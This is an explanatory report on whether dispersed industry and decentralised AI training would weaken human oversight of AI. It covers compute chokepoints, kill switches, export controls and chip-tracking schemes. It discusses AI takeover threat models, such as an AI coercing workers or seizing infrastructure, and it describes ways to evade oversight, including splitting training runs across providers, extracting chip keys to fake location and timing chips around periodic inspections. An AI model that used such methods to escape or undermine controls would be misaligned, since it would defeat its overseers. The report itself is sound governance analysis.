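# Would many small, dispersed industrial units weaken human control over AI?

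## Why oversight relies on large facilities

Companies train their most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models on at least tens of thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that draw as much electricity as a town. A few factories make those chips, using machines, refined materials and power from a few suppliers. Many proposals for keeping AI under human control rely on this physical infrastructure, because inspectors can visit data centres, governments can refuse to export chips, and grid operators can cut the power.

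Proposals of this kind assume that the plants that matter are few, large and hard to hide. That may change. Solar panels already compete with power stations, and factories, mines and computing might conceivably also shift to small, standard, mass-produced units spread across thousands of sites. Whether people would still control AI in such an economy is an open question, and the answer depends on how large facilities help an overseer, meaning a regulator, inspector or accountable operator with the authority to watch or stop an activity.

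### Granular and lumpy technologies

Energy research has the best-developed vocabulary for size. Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020), in *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, call a technology granular when it comes in small, cheap units and grows by adding more of them, as solar panels do. A lumpy technology comes in large, costly, indivisible plants, such as conventional nuclear reactors. The difference is one of degree. The team measured it by the capacity of a single unit in megawatts and by its cost in dollars, and used the two measures interchangeably because they were so closely correlated.

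The researchers also found that technologies with cheaper units spread faster, measured by the time each took to grow from 1 to 50 per cent of its market. The relationship is loose, with unit cost accounting for about 22 per cent of the variation. Cars, which are fairly small units, took a very long time to spread because roads and towns had to change with them. Costs also fell faster for smaller units as experience built up, and unit size accounted for about a third of the variation. That result held when the researchers measured experience by the number of units produced instead of total capacity, which removes the savings from building bigger units. In a set of 350 electricity projects, the risk of cost overruns tended to rise with size for hydro, nuclear and thermal plants and to fall with size for solar and wind farms, which consist of many copies of one module.

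Overseers get less warning when an industry grows by repeat orders, because it can double in size before anyone has drafted a rule. A reactor, by contrast, takes years to license and build, and everyone involved knows about it.

The advantages hold only under certain conditions. A granular option has to be a real substitute for the lumpy one, and Wilson and colleagues found no granular substitute for steelmaking, cement or long-distance flights. Manufacturers have to settle on a standard design before they can mass-produce it. The units need infrastructure to connect to and, in large numbers, software to coordinate them. Politics matters too, since governments have long preferred to back big projects. Small products often come from very large plants, and much of the saving comes from that scale. Larger output per factory explains over a third of the fall in solar module costs between 2001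 and 2012. All of this evidence concerns energy, so applying it to chip factories or chemical works is an extrapolation.

### What an overseer can do at a large plant

People who speak of "control" over a facility usually mean some combination of the power to see that it exists, count what is in it, withhold the supplies it needs, or stop it. An overseer can easily have one of these powers without another. Outsiders can spot a plant in a hostile country by satellite but be unable to stop it, and an exporter can withhold a machine without knowing which building it was meant for.

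The most careful case for using these powers on AI concerns compute, the hardware and processing used to train and run AI models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues for compute governance, which means steering AI by tracking, allocating or restricting that hardware. It argues that compute is suited to this because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable and has a concentrated supply chain, properties that data and algorithms mostly lack. These four properties correspond fairly closely to the four powers, though not one to one.

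Oversight depends partly on detecting where AI computing takes place, which is easier when facilities are large. An eight-chip server of a recently common type draws 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 chips needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling. A facility that size needs permits, a large grid connection and up to several billion dollars, and it is visible in satellite images. By one estimate, only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Even so, an owner could bury a facility or hide it inside another industrial site, and satellite images don't reveal which models it runs. Detection might also become harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites. More generally, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) predicts that AI's physical dependence will fall towards that of ordinary software if capable systems come to need fewer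 resources.

An inspector who knows how many chips a company owns can estimate the largest model it could train, because chips are discrete objects with known speeds, memory and connection bandwidth. No comparable measure exists for the talent of the company's researchers.

Withholding compute relies on two of its properties, excludability and a concentrated supply chain. Compute is excludable because the company that holds a chip, often a cloud provider that rents it out, can generally keep others from using it, whereas a published algorithm is hard to control. The supply chain has chokepoints, which are places or firms that production has to pass through. According to Sastry and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence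 in Big Tech* (2026) finds the chain still concentrated at several stages, from design software to memory and packaging, none of which can replace another. A government that controls any of these chokepoints can restrict supply to everyone downstream.

Stopping a job also depends on excludability, meaning that whoever holds a chip can disconnect it from its network or power. In practice, this is usually done with software. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists among the company's safeguards a central system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. According to the company's *Control Room* page, the system connects to every research workload that runs a model, works alongside monitors that look for misaligned behaviour, and is built to cut off model output if the system itself fails. The 35 seconds start when someone decides to intervene, so they don't include the time it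 takes to notice a problem. The system also depends on one company having authority over all the machines, so it could not stop the same job if the hardware belonged to ten thousand unrelated owners.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation can keep its legal authority over an AI system and physical access to it, yet be unwilling to shut it down because finance, logistics or medicine has come to rely on it and no alternative works. Fallback systems and staff who remember how to do the job would make a shutdown less disruptive. Small units might also help, since an operator can turn off one of a thousand without bringing down a service.

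Some strategists would rely on rival states to stop AI projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that seeks dominance through AI can expect its competitors to sabotage the project. The measures escalate from espionage and covert tampering with training runs, through open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, to missile strikes and wider hostilities. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that the threat is credible because data centres are hard to defend. A single national project would be easy to see from orbit, above-ground buildings cannot withstand hypersonic missiles, and building underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

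Dispersal would weaken the top of this ladder most, because a missile strike needs a known location. The lower rungs seem less affected, since spies and hackers can still reach a scattered project if its sites share code and staff. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss the problem only briefly. They suggest that in a far future when AI development needs less centralisation, AI inspectors could help by checking code on site and reporting only on compliance.

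### The physical-barrier argument

Another argument, which this report calls the physical-barrier argument, is that people have some protection even if no overseer acts, because an AI cannot displace humans while it depends on plants and supply chains that people run. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the course of AI, argues that data centres need electricity, and that people run the power plants and make the spare parts. Processors last about five to seven years, and replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains in existence, with only a few key companies at each step and much of the know-how in engineers' heads. An AI that killed everyone would therefore soon stop working.

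An AI could try to learn all the necessary skills beforehand, but it would have to test them, and people would notice an AI practising semiconductor manufacture far more easily than they would notice it lying. It might instead coerce or persuade the workers it needs. AI Impacts answers that it would have to win over skilled people all over the world, which is much harder than winning over a chosen few. The argument assumes an AI that has long-term goals and cares about its own survival. It is also about sudden extermination, so it is less reassuring about an AI that gains power slowly while the workers keep working.

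The argument has two different parts, which writers often combine. The first is that large plants are so few and conspicuous that people would see an AI trying to take them over or build its own. The second is that even a plant nobody is watching needs experienced workers to keep it running.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate how long AI will depend on human labour. They discuss "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI joined to enough mines, factories and robots to maintain and expand itself without human help. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty, and his median is fifty. He suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might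 need decades to restart the fabs, the factories that make chips. Cotra replies that companies have strong commercial reasons to train AI in those skills, and that a sufficiently capable system could recover the rest by trial and error. Much of their disagreement is about robots. She thinks control software is the main thing holding humanoid robots back, while he doubts that their hands, durability and repair costs are anywhere near good enough.

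Small units would weaken oversight that relies on the size of facilities, because a workshop is harder to spot than a fab. But there are limits to how well a great many workshops can be hidden. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a forum post, argues that a robot economy able to replace the human one would have to grow to a comparable size, and that concealing it could be difficult.

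The effect on labour is less obvious, but scattered equipment may need more human workers. Wilson and colleagues found that more granular energy facilities create more jobs per unit of energy over their lifetimes. Lee notes that if a mine in Chile needs a person for the 1 per cent of the work that a robot cannot do, that person has to be in Chile. These workers might be easier to replace, however, because fitting a standard panel takes less rare skill than tuning a lithography machine. Wilson and colleagues also found that cheaper technologies have fewer component parts.

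Automation is the deciding factor in whether humans keep control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) observes that machines have always needed human labour to complement them, so adding more machines eventually stops raising output. AI combined with dextrous robots could end that pattern, and industry could then make its own parts, factories and power plants, whether its units were large or small. A vast automated fab would be easy to find but would need nobody inside it. A million small workshops could be very hard to detect, but if they still relied on human workers, they could stop within weeks of those workers going home.

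### Three layers that can disperse separately

Discussions of "decentralised" industry tend to blur three layers of production: the units already in use (the installed base), the factories that make them, and the materials and machines those factories need. Rooftop solar is dispersed in the first layer, but that alone does not show how concentrated the factories are, or the refineries that supply them. For AI, the layers are the chips in data centres, the fabs that make them, and the lithography machines and refined minerals the fabs need. Mineral refining can be highly concentrated. *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (van de Graaf, 2025) reports that China controls 80 to 90 per cent of global refining for several critical materials.

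An overseer's ability to see, count and stop units matters most among those already installed, where the activity happens. Withholding new units upstream works slowly because installed units keep running until they wear out, which could take several years for AI processors. The delay may be shorter for granular technologies in general, since cheaper units tend to have shorter lives.

How much control would survive dispersal depends largely on how far up the supply chain the dispersal reaches. If all three layers shrink and machines do the work, overseers lose their leverage, because no plant is large enough to find or worth closing. If the units are dispersed but their production stays concentrated, the leverage moves to whoever makes them. Some expect the decisive plants, above all chip fabs, to stay large whatever happens to the rest of industry. Others regard chokepoints as a danger, since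 a government, company or AI that captured one could use it against everybody else.

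## The case that many small units would end that leverage

People who expect dispersal to end human leverage over AI could argue as follows. Overseers rely on finding and shutting a few large plants. Once robots can do factory work, industry will grow fastest by building whatever it can finish soonest, which will mostly be small, standard units. AI computing will also spread over many modest sites, some of them in networks that nobody runs. Machines will operate and replace this equipment, so production will no longer stop when workers go home. Inspectors will find some sites, but the rest will keep working, and new ones will appear faster than anyone can close them.

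No author seems to have made this argument for industry as a whole, though AI governance researchers have made it for computing. Forecasters and economists have given reasons why automated factories might be cheap, small or quick to build, mostly without discussing oversight.

### AI training that nobody runs

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two developments that policy debates often confuse. Distributed training means training one model across several distant sites under one coordinator. AI companies already do this, largely because they struggle to get enough electricity in one place. Decentralised training means training one model on hardware pooled by many owners, with no central coordinator. Both rely on new methods that let sites exchange data less often, in some cases 500 times less often, so ordinary internet connections might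 be enough.

Either development makes training harder to detect. The largest training runs of 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, which Kryś and colleagues equate to the needs of about 80,000 households. Spread evenly over a thousand sites, 100 megawatts is 100 kilowatts per site, enough for about 80 households, and a load that size hardly stands out. *Beyond Training* (2026) extends the point to inference (running finished models), where many small deployments may together rival one large one without any being big enough to attract attention. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the most advanced training runs could become harder to detect within a decade if distributed training continues to scale.

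That work also reports a broader objection from a sceptic named Mueller. He holds that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would take total control of the world's distributed computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best. But overseers would need much less than total control if the most capable models still required a large share of the world's specialised chips. His objection would therefore be weaker for those models, which worry governments most, than for modest ones.

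The loss of an off-switch seems more serious than the loss of visibility. In distributed training, the coordinating company can halt the run, and a government can order it to do so. A fully peer-to-peer network has no such company. Its machines coordinate directly, newcomers can join without anyone's approval, and when one machine fails the others reorganise and continue. Kryś and colleagues see no obvious point of accountability or intervention in such a network. They add that people who build decentralised AI acknowledge the "no off-switch" problem but have no clear solution.

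They compare this with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A developer cannot take back a published model, but anyone who wants to run it at scale still needs expensive hardware, typically in a data centre, where a government can intervene. A true peer-to-peer network could remove that last means of control as well.

No project had reached full decentralisation when Kryś and colleagues wrote. Most networks kept either a central server that synchronised the model or an organisation that assigned the work, and an overseer could have acted against either. Several start-ups aim to do without both. Some developers pursue decentralisation specifically to reduce the power of concentrated computing. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) describes decentralised training as a direct attack on the compute bottleneck that would let networks of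 smaller actors train capable models.

Kryś and colleagues still see a role for compute governance, and they expect export controls on chips to stay relevant for the foreseeable future. The new methods change how developers can use compute, but not how much of it they need, so those with the most chips keep their advantage. The largest cloud companies can also adopt any technique that works. Very fast memory, which often accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips, makes that hardware too expensive for most volunteers. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the most prominent decentralised start-ups had raised about $145 million between them, while one large data centre can cost billions.

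A computing network with no operator would be very hard to switch off. It is unclear whether such a network could train a model dangerous enough to need switching off. That depends on training results, which a later section examines.

### Why automated industry might build quickly and cheaply

Factory owners have no comparable wish to escape a central operator. The case for small factories is economic and starts from the value of speed.

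Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. He starts from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, such as how much ore, coal and electricity go into a dollar's worth of steel. He adds figures for the equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out, and replaces the workers with robots and computers. He then calculates how fast this economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made, which economists call the von Neumann growth rate.

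With factories running around the clock, Binder gets a growth rate of 0.79 a year, so output doubles in about ten and a half months. The robots make little difference to the result, since the rate would rise only to 0.85 if labour cost nothing. The limit on growth is how quickly factories, machines and power plants can produce more of themselves.

That is why construction time matters. Steel and concrete in a half-built factory produce nothing, and in an economy that doubles every year the lost output is large. Binder measures this effect by the lag between committing resources to a structure and getting use from them. He estimates that the lag is about half the construction time, because builders add materials gradually until just before the plant opens. The rates below assume no delay for equipment. The building times use his estimate of one half, and the doubling times are calculated from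 the rates.

| Lag for structures | Approximate building time | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| 3 months | 6 months | 0.73 | 0.9 years |
| 6 months | 1 year | 0.68 | 1.0 years |
| 1 year | 2 years | 0.60 | 1.2 years |
| 2 years | 4 years | 0.49 | 1.4 years |

A simpler model explains the pattern. Suppose that capital makes new capital at a rate *a*, but each addition takes a time *τ* to become useful. The growth rate *g* then satisfies *g = a × e^(−gτ)*. With no lag, *g* equals *a*, so making the machines twice as productive would double growth. With a two-year lag on everything and *a* at 0.79, *g* is about 0.37, and doubling the machines' productivity would raise it by only about 44 per cent, to 0.54. Building slowly therefore reduces growth more as the technology improves.

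Fast growth also favours cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder points out that if the economy doubles every year, it will grow more than a billion-fold during the life of a 30-year machine. The machine will make almost all of its output when it is a negligible part of the economy, so the extra cost of durability is mostly wasted. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists "cheap, disposable, infrastructure" among the topics of its interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026).

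Binder thinks that builders could save 10 to 20 per cent of capital this way without much extra wear. Physical limits constrain larger savings, because a foundation has to support its load and a power line has to carry its current. His estimates of those limits came from the AI model Claude and were not based on measurements. On those estimates, redesign would add a little under 0.17 to a growth rate of 0.68, and about half of the gain would come from cheaper non-residential buildings.

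All of these rates are upper limits. When Binder allows for costlier mining, construction lags and a plausible amount of consumption, the rate at round-the-clock operation drops to 0.32 a year, a doubling time of 2.2 years. He also assumes full automation from the start. Vasco Grilo, commenting on the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks Binder's work shows that such growth is possible but gives very little information about how likely it is.

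Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, reach a similar speed by cruder methods. They picture robot factories that build more and better robot factories. In 2022, US manufacturing produced about half as much value as its physical capital was worth, which suggests that the capital could reproduce itself in about two years. They shorten this to roughly one year by assuming that AI would manage the plants better. They also calculate that a humanoid robot would pay for itself in about a year, though they put less weight on that method. They call the study a rough research note. It bears on human control because, as they observe, many routes by which AI might overthrow humanity involve AI gaining control of new physical infrastructure, and faster growth would bring that possibility closer.

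### From quick to small, and from small to scattered

None of this shows that factories would be small. Binder's model doesn't include plant sizes or locations. Quick construction doesn't require small plants either. He cites Tesla's very large Shanghai factory, which was built in 168 days. One of his examples of a method that would suit cheap robot labour is the steel mill of 1947, which used more workers and less capital per ton than a modern mill but was still much larger than a workshop.

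Other writers do link speed to size. Davidson and Hadshar argue that smaller objects are faster to build, and point to bacteria, which multiply faster than larger organisms. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Freitas and Merkle compare designs for machines that copy themselves and find that copying time rises roughly with the fourth root of mass. On that rule, a machine with a ten-thousandth of the mass would copy itself ten times as fast. They judge that the designs they list lie close to this trend, but the scatter is wide. A 443-ton design would have taken about 54 years to copy itself, a 100-ton lunar factory that NASA proposed in the 1980s one year, and a 20-kilogram machine from another proposal about four and a half months. Nobody had built any of the three.

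The engineer Carl Feynman goes furthest, describing in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024) an "Autofac", a metal shed about a metre across, full of robot arms and machine tools, that would make copies of itself. In a comment on Binder's series, he argues that most industrial processes run five times faster at a fifth of the size, and calculates a doubling time of about five weeks. He concedes that ovens and electric motors are exceptions. To copy itself, the shed would also need a source of steel, wire and heat-resistant furnace linings, which today come from much bigger plants.

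The most developed argument for small factories concerns the cost of switching products. *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology* (Fang, Tao and Li, 2026) calculates the smallest production run that breaks even by adding fixed costs to switching costs and dividing the sum by the profit on each item. If a factory spends $20,000 on fixed costs and $80,000 on retooling, and earns $10 per item, it has to make 10,000 items to break even. If a general-purpose robot can learn the new job in minutes and retooling costs almost nothing, about 2,000 items are enough, and a small factory near its customers can compete with a giant one far away.

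Fang and colleagues also calculate how reliable a factory must be to run without staff on site. On a line of 50 stations that each work 99 per cent of the time, about 60 per cent of products get through without a fault. At 99.9 per cent per station, 95 per cent do, and at 99.99 per cent, 99.5 per cent do. Somewhere in that narrow range, people could begin to handle faults remotely. Factories would then no longer need to be near a workforce and could move to dry, sunny places that suit machines.

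Their paper is theoretical and does not discuss oversight. It also covers only one reason for large factories. Better robots reduce the cost of switching from one garment to another, but they don't make a blast furnace or a chip-making machine cheaper to buy, and their cost has to be spread over a large output. The argument therefore applies best to assembly, clothing and similar work, where labour and retooling matter most.

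Small units need not be scattered, either. A solar farm has thousands of small panels in one field, visible to satellites. An automated economy might well build its standard modules side by side to save on transport and grid connections. Overseers would lose visibility only if owners spread the modules out, for example to be near customers, use cheap local power or hide.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder gives a different reason why people might fail to stop the build-out. He argues that an automated economy "could be built almost anywhere" and would be so profitable that some government would permit it. If one US state banned the robots, factories would open in the next one. If the United States and China both abstained, they would still have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the technology. This argument depends on the number of governments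 and would hold even if every factory were enormous and plainly visible.

The change would take years. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the move from today's economy and finds that energy output would take about four years to double for the first time, though later doublings would be much faster. Robot numbers would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Machinery makes up about 1 per cent of the US economy now and would have to reach about 17 per cent for the economy to grow at its fastest, so early growth would depend on an industry that is still small. Overseers would have some time to act and would know which industry to watch.

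### Knowing about sites and stopping them

If production does scatter, how much an overseer loses depends on whether the overseer wants to detect an activity or stop it. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the two losses can differ.

If inspectors have an independent 5 per cent chance of finding each of 100 small sites, they have about a 99.4 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95^100). On average, however, they find only five, which leaves 95 per cent of the capacity working, and the chance of finding ten or more is under 3 per cent. If the same capacity were in one large site that inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of finding, they would be less likely to learn that anything was going on, but on average they would find 90 per cent of the capacity.

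| | 100 small sites | One large site |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding each site | 5% | 90% |
| Chance of finding at least one | 99.4% | 90% |
| Average share of capacity found | 5% | 90% |

Dispersal can therefore make a secret programme harder to hide and much harder to end. For the kinds of leverage in the previous section, this means that a government that only needs proof, to accuse a rival or threaten retaliation, might do quite well against scattered sites, but one that needs to shut the activity down would do very badly. If inspectors repeated the search, with a fresh 5 per cent chance of finding each site every time, they would need 45 rounds to find 90 per cent of the sites, and the owner could be building more in the meantime. In an economy that doubled every year, inspectors would have to close half of all sites annually just to keep the number level.

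False alarms would add to the inspectors' work, a smaller problem with a plant the size of a chip factory because few other sites look like one. Suppose 100,000 legitimate workshops look much like the 100 the inspectors want, and their method wrongly flags 1 per cent of the legitimate ones. They then have to investigate 1,000 legitimate workshops along with the five real finds.

The calculation assumes that inspectors' chances of finding each site are independent, which is rarely true, and the assumption can fail in opposite directions. If every site uses the same disguise, inspectors may see through it at all of them or at none. In the extreme case, they have a 5 per cent chance of finding all 100 sites and a 95 per cent chance of finding none. They still find 5 per cent of sites on average, but their chance of finding at least one, and so learning about the programme, falls from 99.4 per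 cent to 5 per cent.

Finding one site can also lead inspectors to others. Suppose all 100 sites buy from the same supplier, and each site that inspectors find has a one in five chance of containing papers that lead them to the supplier's customer list. Each site then has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the whole network, and the chance that at least one of the 100 does so is about 63 per cent. The average share of capacity that inspectors find rises from 5 per cent to about 65 per cent. The sites are as small and well hidden as before, so the increase comes entirely from their shared supplier.

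### What scattered sites still share

Small sites can share an owner, a network and suppliers, and an overseer can act on any of these without finding each site. This is the best reply to the view that dispersal ends control.

A company that runs a thousand identical workshops still has managers whom a court can order to close them. The same holds for AI training across many data centres under one coordinator, so Kryś and colleagues draw an important distinction. Spreading the machines out makes them harder for an overseer to see, while removing the coordinator also leaves the overseer with no one to contact. Sites that work together also give investigators something to trace, because computers that train one model have to exchange updates and workshops that make parts for one another have to ship them.

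Dependence on shared suppliers may be the hardest to remove. *Beyond Training* proposes control of specialised chips as a fallback where nobody can monitor scattered computing. Davidson and Hadshar describe a similar dependence in physical production. They doubt that single robots will copy themselves, and expect instead a whole set of factories in which each makes parts for machines that make other parts. Such a set can grow only as fast as its scarcest part allows. If one plant makes a bearing or a chip that all the others need, a government that controls that plant can slow the rest, wherever they are.

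That hold would last until the scattered factories could make everything they need, including the plants that now supply them. Until then, installed units would wear out sooner than they do now, because the industry would have saved money by making them less durable.

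## The case that control would move to the makers of the units

Factories that stay hidden may still all buy from the same supplier. Some AI governance researchers think scattered computing will remain controllable for a similar reason. They argue that the number of sites holding chips matters little as long as only a few companies make the chips and only a few can afford them in bulk.

The reasoning extends to other granular technologies. Small units compete with large plants only once manufacturers have settled on a standard design, as Wilson and colleagues found for energy. Long production runs of a standard design cost less per unit, because designing the unit and tooling up the factory cost about the same for ten thousand copies as for a million. If those fixed costs come to $500 million, they add $50,000 to each unit in a run of 10,000 but only $500 in a run of a million. Firms with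 long runs can undercut the rest until a few of them supply most of the market. A government with authority over those few can order them to record every sale, limit quantities or refuse certain buyers, without having to find the sites where the units operate.

Standardisation does not always lead to concentration. Bolts are highly standardised, but many firms make them because the tools are cheap and widely available. Production stays with a few firms only where fixed costs are large compared with the whole market, or where rivals cannot copy the know-how. The flexible robots that Fang and colleagues describe would weaken the argument here, since a factory that can switch products in minutes doesn't need a long production run to break even. Control over makers would probably weaken first in assembly and clothing, and last in chips and precision machinery.

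A manufacturer also needs a reason to refuse a sale. It makes its money by selling, so it will seldom turn away a paying customer unless a law requires it. If the makers are in rival countries, a buyer refused by one can go to another.

### Who makes AI chips and who buys them

AI chips are the clearest example. Each is a standard unit that one person can carry, and a few plants make nearly all of the most advanced ones, for reasons the next section covers. The chips also have few buyers. In *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz say that only around a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train a frontier model, even if each combines several sites. A government could therefore track the chip purchases of these well-known firms instead of searching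 for the sites.

A developer might rent chips instead of buying them. Heim and Pilz reply that cloud companies already record how much computing each customer uses and how much data it moves, so they know who is renting on a large scale. If the companies shared these records with each other, a customer could not avoid notice by splitting its work among them. Sites that train together would also need a lot of fibre-optic cable between them, and the construction work to lay it is easy to spot.

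According to Transformer, growing use of reinforcement learning could undermine this. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores, which requires fewer exchanges between chips than the earlier stage of training on text. As developers rely on it more, they could use smaller sites and do without the special cables. Ege Erdil, a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, cautions in the same article that nobody understands this kind of training well yet. But the change would mainly make buildings and cables harder to notice. Developers would still need to buy chips, and a government could still track the purchases as long as a few firms did most of the buying. If thousands of small firms each bought a modest number, the list of a dozen buyers would be of little use, and only the makers' sales records would show the total.

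Kryś and colleagues also expect export controls to stay relevant. They suggest extending the controls to the equipment that links chips inside a server and to the speed of a chip's memory, which would give governments more precise control over large-scale training.

They are less confident about rented computing. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. A developer who wanted to avoid notice could split a run of that size among ten cloud companies, each of which would see a tenth of it. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring. The methods that let distant sites train together make it easier. Cloud companies might detect it by comparing the volume and destination of their customers' traffic, but a careful developer can make the pattern hard to spot. In one training run over the internet, the machines synchronised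 only once every 38 minutes. Kryś and colleagues warn that work on customer identity checks and monitoring is moving too slowly to deal with the risk.

### Following chips after the sale

Refusing a buyer works only if the seller knows who the buyer is, and chips may pass through server builders, resellers and cloud companies before anyone uses them. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, told a US Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were taking computers with its chips into China. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he also maintained Nvidia had complied with export controls. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news item on work by the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the restricted Nvidia chips that reached China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. That would be nearly 1.2 million chips if they were all in a recently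 common type of eight-chip server, which draws 10.2 kilowatts. The true number is probably lower because newer chips draw more power.

Buyers can also get around the controls by buying through intermediaries in third countries, or through remote access, where a Chinese developer rents chips that stay in a data centre in, say, Malaysia. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, named both methods in his opening statement, printed in Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

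A new US rule on remote access should stop buyers from using data centres in third countries to get round existing export controls, according to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. It requires a licence for restricted chips in data centres that supply "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. It also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials believe that chips have leaked through those countries, but it makes an exception for American-owned buyers.

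Another part of the rule requires chip factories and packaging firms to vet customers on the US government's behalf. When a designer that the government has not approved asks them to make an advanced chip, they must presume that the chip is restricted, and the rule leaves them fewer ways to show otherwise. This is the clearest example of control through the makers, since only a handful of firms do the vetting. The remote-access part is weaker, because it depends on many cloud companies in many countries knowing who owns their customers.

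A chip registry would make this vetting easier. Each chip would get an identity at the factory, and every later owner would report buying or selling it, so an inspector could compare the registry with the chips in a building. Some proposals for international agreements include registries, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found in April 2026 that these proposals were still concepts or in early negotiation. Domestic rules mostly rely on companies to report their own computing. A 2023 US order required developers and operators of very large clusters to report to the government, but another order revoked it in January 2025. The EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had no independent technical way to check what companies reported.

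Congress may soon require exporters of advanced chips to verify where the chips are. The Chip Security Act would impose this requirement, and in mid-November it was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering for the annual defence bill. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options for verification as inspections, statements by the companies, and location signals from the chips.

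In one design for such signals, a server at a known place sends the chip a coded question that requires the chip's secret key to answer, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, or roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most about 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. The owner can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem further away than it is, but cannot speed one up. However, anyone who extracts the key can use another device in the permitted country to answer for a chip that has left.

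The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, has publicly called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could meet them.

Critics also object that the bill is too loose. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a writer without legal training, points out that the House committee's March version lets the Commerce Department choose among the mechanisms, so the department might never require location signals. Inspections need only be "periodic". An owner who can guess the date can bring chips back before the inspectors arrive, which is why nuclear inspectors rely on random or short-notice visits. The department would also have up to a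 year after the act became law to impose the requirement.

Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026, ahead of the bill, that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips to government auditors. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, cites a Bloomberg report that this is a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls. The tool now covers just over 100,000 chips, about as many as five clusters of 20,000. It depends on customers cooperating, which smugglers' customers won't do.

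Even a perfect location check cannot show what a chip is doing. Some engineers therefore propose meters inside the chip that count its calculations. In one design, thousands of small security blocks each hold an allowance that runs down as the chip works, and the chip stops unless someone renews it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that 10,000 such blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of a leading Nvidia chip. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure and passes all of the chip's data through it. That is easier to protect, but a single failure would defeat it, and nobody has measured how much it would slow the chip. Adapting the performance counters already in Nvidia chips would be the cheapest approach but also the easiest to cheat, because Nvidia built them for finding faults and software can reach them.

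Nobody has a working prototype of a meter designed for regulation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* uses an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then about four more years for metered chips to become common. Chip-making may stay concentrated enough for such a scheme for only about that long. Samar Ansari, who wrote the survey, also doubts that a meter can resist tampering by a determined state. He proposes meters that reveal tampering instead, much as nuclear inspectors try to detect it at the sites they monitor. Such meters would suit a treaty between states that care about being caught, but they would do little to stop an owner who doesn't.

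### When a chokepoint disappears

All of these controls assume that the owners of scattered units must buy something from a supplier they cannot replace. Researchers on self-replicating machines use the term "closure" for the share of its own parts that a set of machines can make. At full closure, the owners need to buy nothing.

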